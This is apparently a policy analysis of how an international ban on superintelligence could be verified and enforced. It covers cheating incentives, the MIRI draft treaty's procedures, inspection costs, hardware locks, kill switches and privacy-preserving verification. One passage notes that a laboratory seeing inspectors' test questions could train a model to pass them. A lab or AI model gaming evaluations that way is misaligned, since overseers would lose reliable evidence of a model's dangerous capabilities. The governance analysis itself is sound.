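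In describing their model, Aarne and Petrie mistakenly write that cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). The correct threshold must hold even when the cheat is certain to win, which means P(W|D) is 1. The condition for stable cooperation is then U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Dividing by U(W) gives 1 − P(doom) < 1/U(W), so P(doom) must be greater than 1 − 1/U(W).

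The two thresholds agree only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, the paper's threshold is too cautious, at 67% instead of 33%. At 3, it is too optimistic, at 33% instead of 67%. For example, if U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 40%, the paper's rule implies that nobody would ever cheat. But a state with a 60% chance of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.08, from cheating, which is more than it gets from cooperating. The mistake does not affect the 74% figure, which comes from the correct condition.

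Inspectors can change a state's decision only within a certain range. Even if they caught every violation immediately, two equal powers would each have about a 50% chance of winning the race that followed. If U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is above 2, a state would accept those odds however good the inspection was. If the product is below 1, no state would cheat even without inspectors. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, inspection therefore matters when U(W) is between about 1.1 and 2.2.

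The same model covers the decision to join. Suppose the leading state has an 80% chance of winning a race, with U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and cooperation is worth 1, so the state would rather race than sign. It would sign if it put P(doom) above 17%, or if the other side made concessions that raised the value of cooperation above 1.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions for a reluctant leader.

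### Why verification may be more stable than locks

The model shows why Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable than rulesets. A state whose chips aren't locked can respond as soon as it discovers cheating, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. If the chance is 60%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, and the agreement holds. But a state that had escaped the locks while its rival was still under them might have a 90% chance, which would make cheating worth 1.22.

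Locks make cheating harder to begin, because a state must first find a reliable way around them, but they also make successful cheating more rewarding. Which effect matters more depends on how often states find one, and nobody can know that yet because the locks do not exist.

The ranking would reverse if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive advantage, because a quick response would come too late and physically blocking the work would be safer. Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible in April 2025. But their argument depends on verification working almost in real time. If inspectors needed two weeks to notice a violation, a two-week project could succeed.

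Unlocked chips would also make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous, because both sides could immediately start using methods they had considered too risky. In the model, a higher P(doom) makes cheating less attractive, so this added danger helps prevent a collapse. Relying on this would be reckless, because a government that underestimated the danger would cheat anyway, and the race that followed would be worse for everyone.

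### The assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that the victim of cheating will respond by racing. Under an ordinary AI agreement it probably would, but a ban exists because its supporters think the race itself could be fatal. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has no good reason to start its own project in response to a rival's. A rival that understood this could expect to race alone, with a chance of winning far above 50%. The worried government would need another threat, such as sabotage, to deter cheating.

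The two enforcers may also disagree about the risk. If U(W) is 1.5 and one government puts P(doom) at 90%, cheating is worth at most 0.15 to that government. If the other puts P(doom) at 5%, it will cheat once its chance of winning passes 70%. The ban's stability depends on the less worried government, whose rival would be less willing to race.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that defeat by a human rival is probably better than destruction by AI, although they value both at 0. If defeat by a rival were worth 0.3, a failed gamble would be less bad, and the limit would fall from 74% to about 68%.

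They also admit that when the risk is high, the model reaches the impossible conclusion that no chance of winning, however great, would tempt anyone to cheat. In reality, a state with a commanding lead could slow down and take more care. Cheating while others comply would therefore be tempting because it would both improve a state's chance of winning and give it time to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

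Suspicion can undermine an agreement that is stable under the formula. Suppose U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) is 10% and whoever cheats first has a 60% chance of winning. Cheating first is worth 0.81, and being cheated on is worth 1.35 × 0.4, or 0.54. If a state thinks its rival will cheat with probability q, cooperation is worth 1 − 0.46q, which falls below 0.81 once q passes about 41%. A state might then cheat because it feared being second, even though it would have preferred the agreement to last. Regular inspection helps even if it never finds a violation, because it gives each side evidence that the other is still complying.

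Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small violation if the cheater had not gained too much. Finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others, so the cheater would have to accept more intrusive inspections for a while. Their model doesn't include this kind of recovery, because in it every violation ends the agreement.

### Punishing a member of the Executive Council

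The MIRI draft agreement has a procedure for violations, but it would work much better against an ordinary party than against the United States or China. Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to step in or request a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site.

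These deadlines are short for a treaty; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, more than 40 times the draft's limit. In the 24 hours before an inspection, it could perform nearly nine times the limit.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. An accused Council member could veto all of these. Article XII also mentions an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

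The accuser can still take Protective Actions, such as sabotage, military strikes or seizing chips, on its own. Except in an emergency, it should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. It must publish what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for conquest or regime change.

Article II broadens this power by counting any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. China would only have to prove that an American laboratory had exceeded the limit without permission, not what the laboratory intended. This is useful against an enforcer that calls its project safety research, but it also puts a run slightly over 10^24 FLOP in the same category as a real bid for superintelligence. The only safeguard against an excessive response is proportionality, which the acting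 state would judge for itself.

The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but here too either superpower could block a finding against itself. The other parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression or retaliate for it. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after a missile has hit one of its data centres.

Sanctions could still deter a state from cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's first case, a penalty worth 10% of the value of cooperation would raise the limit from 74% to 81%, and a penalty worth 35% of that value would deter even a state certain to win. But these figures assume that the cheat would suffer the penalty. Trade sanctions take months or years to hurt a large economy, and a state that had already won the race could probably make its rivals lift them.

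Open withdrawal would create further problems. A departing state must surrender or disable its large clusters during the twelve-month notice period, but Article XV sets no earlier deadline for any of them. It also doesn't remove a departing superpower from the Council, so for up to a year that member could keep vetoing decisions, including any on where its surrendered chips should go. Council members also fund the technical body, so a departure could cut that body's budget just when it needed more inspectors.

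After the year is up, the former member would still be subject to Protective Actions if it worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned in 2006 even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea kept its weapons, and it had no veto to block the sanctions.

One of the three ways the draft's commentary suggests to make withdrawal harder is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's clusters. If both switches worked, a state that left would lose its chips. But a state planning to leave would try to disable the switch in its own clusters first. If it succeeded, it could then shut down its rival's clusters, so mutual switches would make one-sided circumvention even more rewarding.

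Another option is a licence that several parties must keep approving, but rivals could then withhold approval from a superpower during an ordinary dispute.

The last suggestion is to put important AI data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the machines if their owner left the agreement. This would give smaller states power over an enforcer, and it would not depend on a lock that the enforcer might secretly break. The host would have to withstand pressure from a superpower, and perhaps a military attempt to recover the chips. The owner could also keep a hidden cluster at home. Even so, a small state could seize the chips on its own soil without a vote in the Council.

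## What each check would cost

The checks would burden even an enforcer that never cheated, for as long as the ban lasted. It would have to spend money, reveal secrets, accept delays, and leave chips idle that could be doing lawful work. These burdens add to those of the ban itself. For instance, a company that can no longer train frontier models loses that business because of the ban, however governments verify compliance.

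The table compares the three checks. Figures marked "arithmetic" are rough calculations from assumptions explained below, not published estimates.

| Check | Money | Secrets | Delay | Lost use of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | $0.3–2 billion a year in salaries for 400 sites (arithmetic) | High: inspectors learn where the chips are and what they can do | Low, unless inspectors must approve each run | High wherever inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing |
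| Shared keys | Unknown: nobody has built a prototype to price | Medium: signers need to see what they approve | High: a refusal can block a run or a repair | About $2 million a day for 100,000 locked chips (arithmetic) |
| Equal hardware limits | 5–10% of the price of each chip (an illustration by its proponents) | Low once the devices work | Low for each run, high when the rules need changing | Low if the devices recognise lawful work; nobody has measured this |

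### What governments have paid for inspection

New START gives the clearest idea of what inspection costs. In 2011, the Pentagon official James Miller gave the Senate an estimate that the Defense Department would spend between $880.5 million and $1,169 million over ten years to carry out the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). The estimate left out any savings from running a smaller force, and it was tentative because the Pentagon had not decided how to eliminate or convert its surplus launchers.

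Little of this money was for inspectors. *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* (Spring and Dodge, 2011) cites a budget of just over $8 million for the treaty's inspection and escort teams in 2012. Spring and Dodge opposed the treaty, so they had no reason to understate its cost. The United States could make 18 inspections a year and had to host 18, so the budget comes to about $220,000 per inspection. Ten years of that budget would be about $80 million, or 7–9% of Miller's total.

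A government also has to keep its inspectors ready. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019) requests $71.1 million for nonproliferation work, on which the agency spent $64.6 million in 2018. The money covered New START, Open Skies, the Chemical Weapons Convention and several other agreements. The agency trained over 100 military linguists and checked the equipment that foreign inspectors brought into American bases. It also stayed ready to resume inspections under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that Russia had suspended.

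Open Skies needed aircraft as well as people. The U.S. Air Force's *Arms Control Implementation* (2019) budgets $189.7 million to develop and $125 million to buy two replacements for the ageing American observation planes. The total is about $315 million, or $293 million if the budget counts one $21.4 million transfer twice, which seems possible. The Air Force's earlier *Arms Control Implementation* (2014) set aside about $25 million over four years for new sensors on the old planes.

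Those planes completed only 65% of their missions on average between 2007 and 2017, mostly because of faults in engines, fuel systems and other ageing parts. They also lacked the range to make full use of the 96 hours the treaty allowed them in the host country. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, two years before the replacements were due to be ready. To make good use of a right to inspect, a state also has to pay for working equipment.

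The International Atomic Energy Agency has spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in recent years. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. That comes to about €210,000 per facility a year. But the agency has no resident team at most of these sites, and it doesn't have to watch the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

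### A rough bill for data centres

Scher and colleagues leave their technical body's budget to the Executive Council, but a rough calculation can still show whether money is likely to be an obstacle.

Suppose the United States and China each declare 200 sites, and each site always has two inspectors on duty. Covering nights, weekends and leave takes about ten people per site, or 4,000 in all. At the $80,000 to $130,000 that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn, salaries would total $320–520 million a year. If governments had to pay $500,000 each to attract people who could otherwise work at an AI company, the total would be $2 billion. Equipment, travel and the search for hidden sites would cost extra, and the search is the hardest part to price because intelligence agencies would do much of it in secret.

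Two billion dollars a year is far more than any arms control inspectorate has cost, but it is small compared with the value of the chips inspectors would guard. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,000 each, the 100,000 H100s in one data centre would cost about $3.1 billion.

The cost is also small compared with what governments spend on weapons. The Congressional Budget Office projects that operating and modernising American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. Kimball (2025), in *Curb the Skyrocketing Cost of U.S. Nuclear Modernization*, calls the American and Russian modernisation campaigns extraordinarily expensive. Governments that believed superintelligence was as dangerous as nuclear weapons could afford to inspect for it.

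### The price of duplicated hardware

Hardware limits would add to the price of every chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build their own guarantee processor and put both in every device. They think the idea would still work if this raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has built a complete device, so nobody knows what one would cost.

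At $31,000 per chip, a 5% overhead adds $1,550 and a 10% overhead adds $3,100. For 100,000 chips, going from 5% to 10% would raise the cost of the overhead from $155 million to $310 million. The extra $155 million would buy each bloc some protection against a back door in the other's processor.

Aarne and Petrie's factory tests would add a little more. They would sample one chip in 1,000, so if the tests ruined every chip they sampled, a batch of 100,000 would lose 100 chips, worth about $3.1 million in total. The security cameras, guards and foreign representatives at each factory would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie don't estimate how much.

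The overhead would probably be higher for the first devices, because makers would have to recover their design costs from fewer chips. Adding devices to old chips could also be expensive, since engineers would have to open working servers and keep each one off until they finished.

### How inspection can expose a state to attack

Even a government that can easily afford inspections may refuse them in order to protect its secrets. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is keeping an agreement. But the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later attack. If the inspecting state needs more access than the host can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms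 race.

The inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show that this fear can be justified. UN inspectors were looking for banned weapons, but American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British forces had bombed those services, among other targets, over four days in December 1998.

The problem is worse for some technologies than others. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has only one purpose, so a rival can monitor it from space without learning much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets.

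Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a spy agency and an army. To check a training limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces.

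An AI ban makes this exposure partly deliberate. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered at a few declared sites because these are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. They expect the threat of disabling them to discourage cheating. The register of sites that each party must submit is therefore also a list of targets. A government might accept this risk to bind its rival, but it would have to consider a war over an unrelated issue, in which the rival could use the list to destroy the computers that run the country's hospitals and military logistics.

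Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. Daley argues that an AI system good enough to spot a forbidden training run in a site's records could also work out the laboratory's research schedule from them. The host also has to worry about what future systems might extract from stored data. If the host responds by sharing less, the inspecting state becomes less sure that the host is complying and demands more access, which makes the host more fearful. Domestic critics of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter inspection.

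### Whether private computation removes the conflict

Privacy-preserving computation might let inspectors check secret data without seeing it. One party runs an agreed program on its own data and shows the other the result, along with proof that it used the right program and data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that this could let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving their secrets away.

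Harack points out that this has an advantage over human inspection. Both governments can examine every line of the program beforehand and confirm that it will keep nothing except the answer, but they can't confirm what an inspector will remember.

Existing products offer a version of this called confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even from the machine's operator and signs a statement of which software it ran. Nvidia's recent AI chips support it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

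For those secrets he proposes combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A commitment is a fingerprint of a file, like the hash in a digital signature, that reveals nothing about its contents. Suppose an American laboratory trains a permitted model:

1. During the run, the hardware computes fingerprints of the code, the data and the model, and gives them to Chinese inspectors at once.
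2. Later, the laboratory brings the actual files to the neutral data centre.
3. A computer there calculates the fingerprints again. If they match, the laboratory has brought the files it really used.
4. An agreed program checks the files against the treaty and reports only whether the run complied.

The arrangement can also protect the inspectors' secrets. They may want to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for instance, and the questions may contain dangerous information. A laboratory that saw them in advance could also train the model to pass.

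Private computation would protect the code, the training data and the model. But to enforce a ban, inspectors also need to know that a site has no other chips and that a state has no other sites, which a fingerprint can't show. For that, they still need serial numbers, power readings and access to buildings, which reveal each site's size, location and capacity. Private computation would therefore help a company worried about its trade secrets more than an army worried about being attacked.

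The answers can also reveal more together than separately. If 400 sites each reported once a day whether they had run a large job, inspectors would have 146,000 yes-or-no answers after a year. By combining these with satellite images and electricity data, inspectors might learn which sites become busy before a military exercise.

Daley wants governments to test how much a monitoring system leaks over many queries and to give the host a record of everything it collected. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it still a conjecture that a whole inspection system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Harack's proposal reduces the conflict without removing it, which could be enough to make an agreement possible where the two governments are already close.

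The three checks also expose different secrets. Whole-lab inspection exposes the most, because inspectors can read a company's code and messages. Under shared keys, a signer may have to see a run's code and data to know what it is approving. Hardware limits, if they worked, would expose the least, since the device could apply the rule without revealing what the chip was doing. But the host would have to trust a device that its rival had helped design and that could monitor everything the chip did.

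### What one refusal costs

With shared keys, delay may do more harm than lost secrets, because a key-holder can cause it simply by not signing. A missing signature could make patients wait longer for a new medical model, or hold up a security fix while anyone who has found the flaw keeps using it.

A missing signature on an operating licence could stop the chips altogether. If AI chips have a useful life of four years, a hundred thousand H100s that cost $3.1 billion lose about $775 million in value each year, or $2.1 million a day. A two-week lock would waste about $30 million and a three-month lock about $190 million. These figures leave out the buildings, the staff and the losses of customers who rely on the chips, which could be much larger.

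These losses would give a stubborn key-holder bargaining power, especially over states with more chips than it has. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of five million H100s, China has 500,000, and a Chinese refusal would lock them all. A month's lock would cost the United States about $3.2 billion and China about $320 million. The United States would do better to grant any concession worth less than $3.2 billion than to sit through the month, while China would gain by holding out for anything worth more than $320 million. China could ask for concessions unrelated to safety, such as lower tariffs or access to American chip designs.

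Real bargaining would be messier, because a government that gives in once can expect more demands. The United States might accept a large loss to avoid setting that precedent. If a majority could extend the existing rules, a single key-holder would lose this leverage, but an alliance large enough to block the extension would still have it.

Approval by inspectors causes a smaller, routine delay. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost around $10,000. If an American and a Chinese inspector, each earning $130,000 a year, spent a week reviewing the smaller run, their pay would come to about $5,000, or half the cost of the run. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the legal maximum, the same review would add only 0.5%. These reviews would therefore burden a university department much more than a large AI company.

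### Slow cables and idle chips

Mutual inspection can also leave chips slow or idle. When inspectors can't otherwise tell lawful from forbidden uses, the MIRI draft lets the technical body slow the connections between chips, cap their speed or memory bandwidth, or limit the numerical precision of their calculations. As a last resort, the operator must switch the chips off.

Slower connections are probably the best of these restrictions, because the chips could still run models that answer users' questions. But they could make large models slower or more expensive to use. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes and would have to run across more than one server. Slower connections would also hinder scientists who simulate the weather or new materials on many connected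 chips, even though they are not training AI.

Capping the chips' speed works badly at large sites. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, slowing every chip to a tenth of its speed would lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP from under three hours to only about 28 hours. To make the run last 30 days, inspectors would have to hold the site to about 0.4% of its capacity, which is close to switching it off.

Limits on precision are better suited to sites that claim to do no AI work. Developers usually train AI with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many scientific simulations use 64 bits. An H100 can do about 30 times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 64, so a site restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would be a poor place to train a model. But the restriction would also stop scientists from mixing high and low precision, which they increasingly do to save time.

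Switching chips off costs the most. Scher and colleagues expect that until better monitoring technology is ready, either inspectors will have to stay on site or the chips will have to stay off. If 100,000 H100s stayed off for two of their four useful years, their owner would lose about $1.55 billion in value (arithmetic). Scher and colleagues would accept such losses to avoid a hidden training run. Their draft also stops production at any chip factory that inspectors can't monitor and lets the Council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

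The agreement's drafters concede that it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate by how much. An estimate would have to separate the damage done by the ban from the damage done by these checks. A good check would reduce the loss, since the draft lets chips keep running wherever inspectors can see that the work is lawful.

Hardware limits could prevent most of this lost use by distinguishing lawful from forbidden work inside the chip. If they mistakenly blocked 1% of the lawful work on 100,000 H100s, the waste would be about $8 million a year, while installing the devices would cost $155–310 million. No one knows whether a real device would make so few mistakes.

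### Which costs the enforcers would bear

Article III of the MIRI draft requires Executive Council members to fund the technical body's regular budget. The United States and China would therefore pay for the inspectors at first, and would decide how to split the bill. Both could afford it, so their agreement to pay would be weak evidence that either meant to obey the ban.

Companies would bear many of the other costs, at least initially. They would have to move chips, accept slower networks and give staff time to inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to put their chips in someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would then have to compensate the owners. For a site with 100,000 new H100s, the chips alone would cost taxpayers $3.1 billion.

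Customers, including those in countries with no say over the rules, would face higher prices and worse service. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would struggle to buy AI chips, since the draft presumes that members will refuse to sell to them.

Because the enforcers have so many chips, they would have the most computing power to lose in a shutdown, the most to reveal to inspectors and the most military secrets at risk. A state that leads in AI has a further reason to object. Daley points out that if states warned each other before training runs, this would suit a state that fears falling behind but weaken the advantage of one that expects a lasting lead.

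A burden tests an enforcer's willingness to be bound only if it would hurt a cheat more than an honest state. Inspectors' salaries don't test this, because both would pay the same. Tamper-resistant limits on government chips would, if they work. An honest government would lose up to 10% of the chips' price and perhaps some speed, while a cheat would also lose the chance to use those chips for a forbidden run.

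Opening military data centres would be an even better test, but an honest government would risk exposing defence secrets, so a refusal would not prove cheating. The government could lower that risk by moving its large AI clusters into separate buildings before inspections began, though it would have to pay for construction and accept some inconvenience. If Washington or Beijing refused to do even that, and relied instead on the lighter checks that Article VII.5 allows at sensitive sites, its rival would have good reason to doubt that it meant to be bound by the ban.
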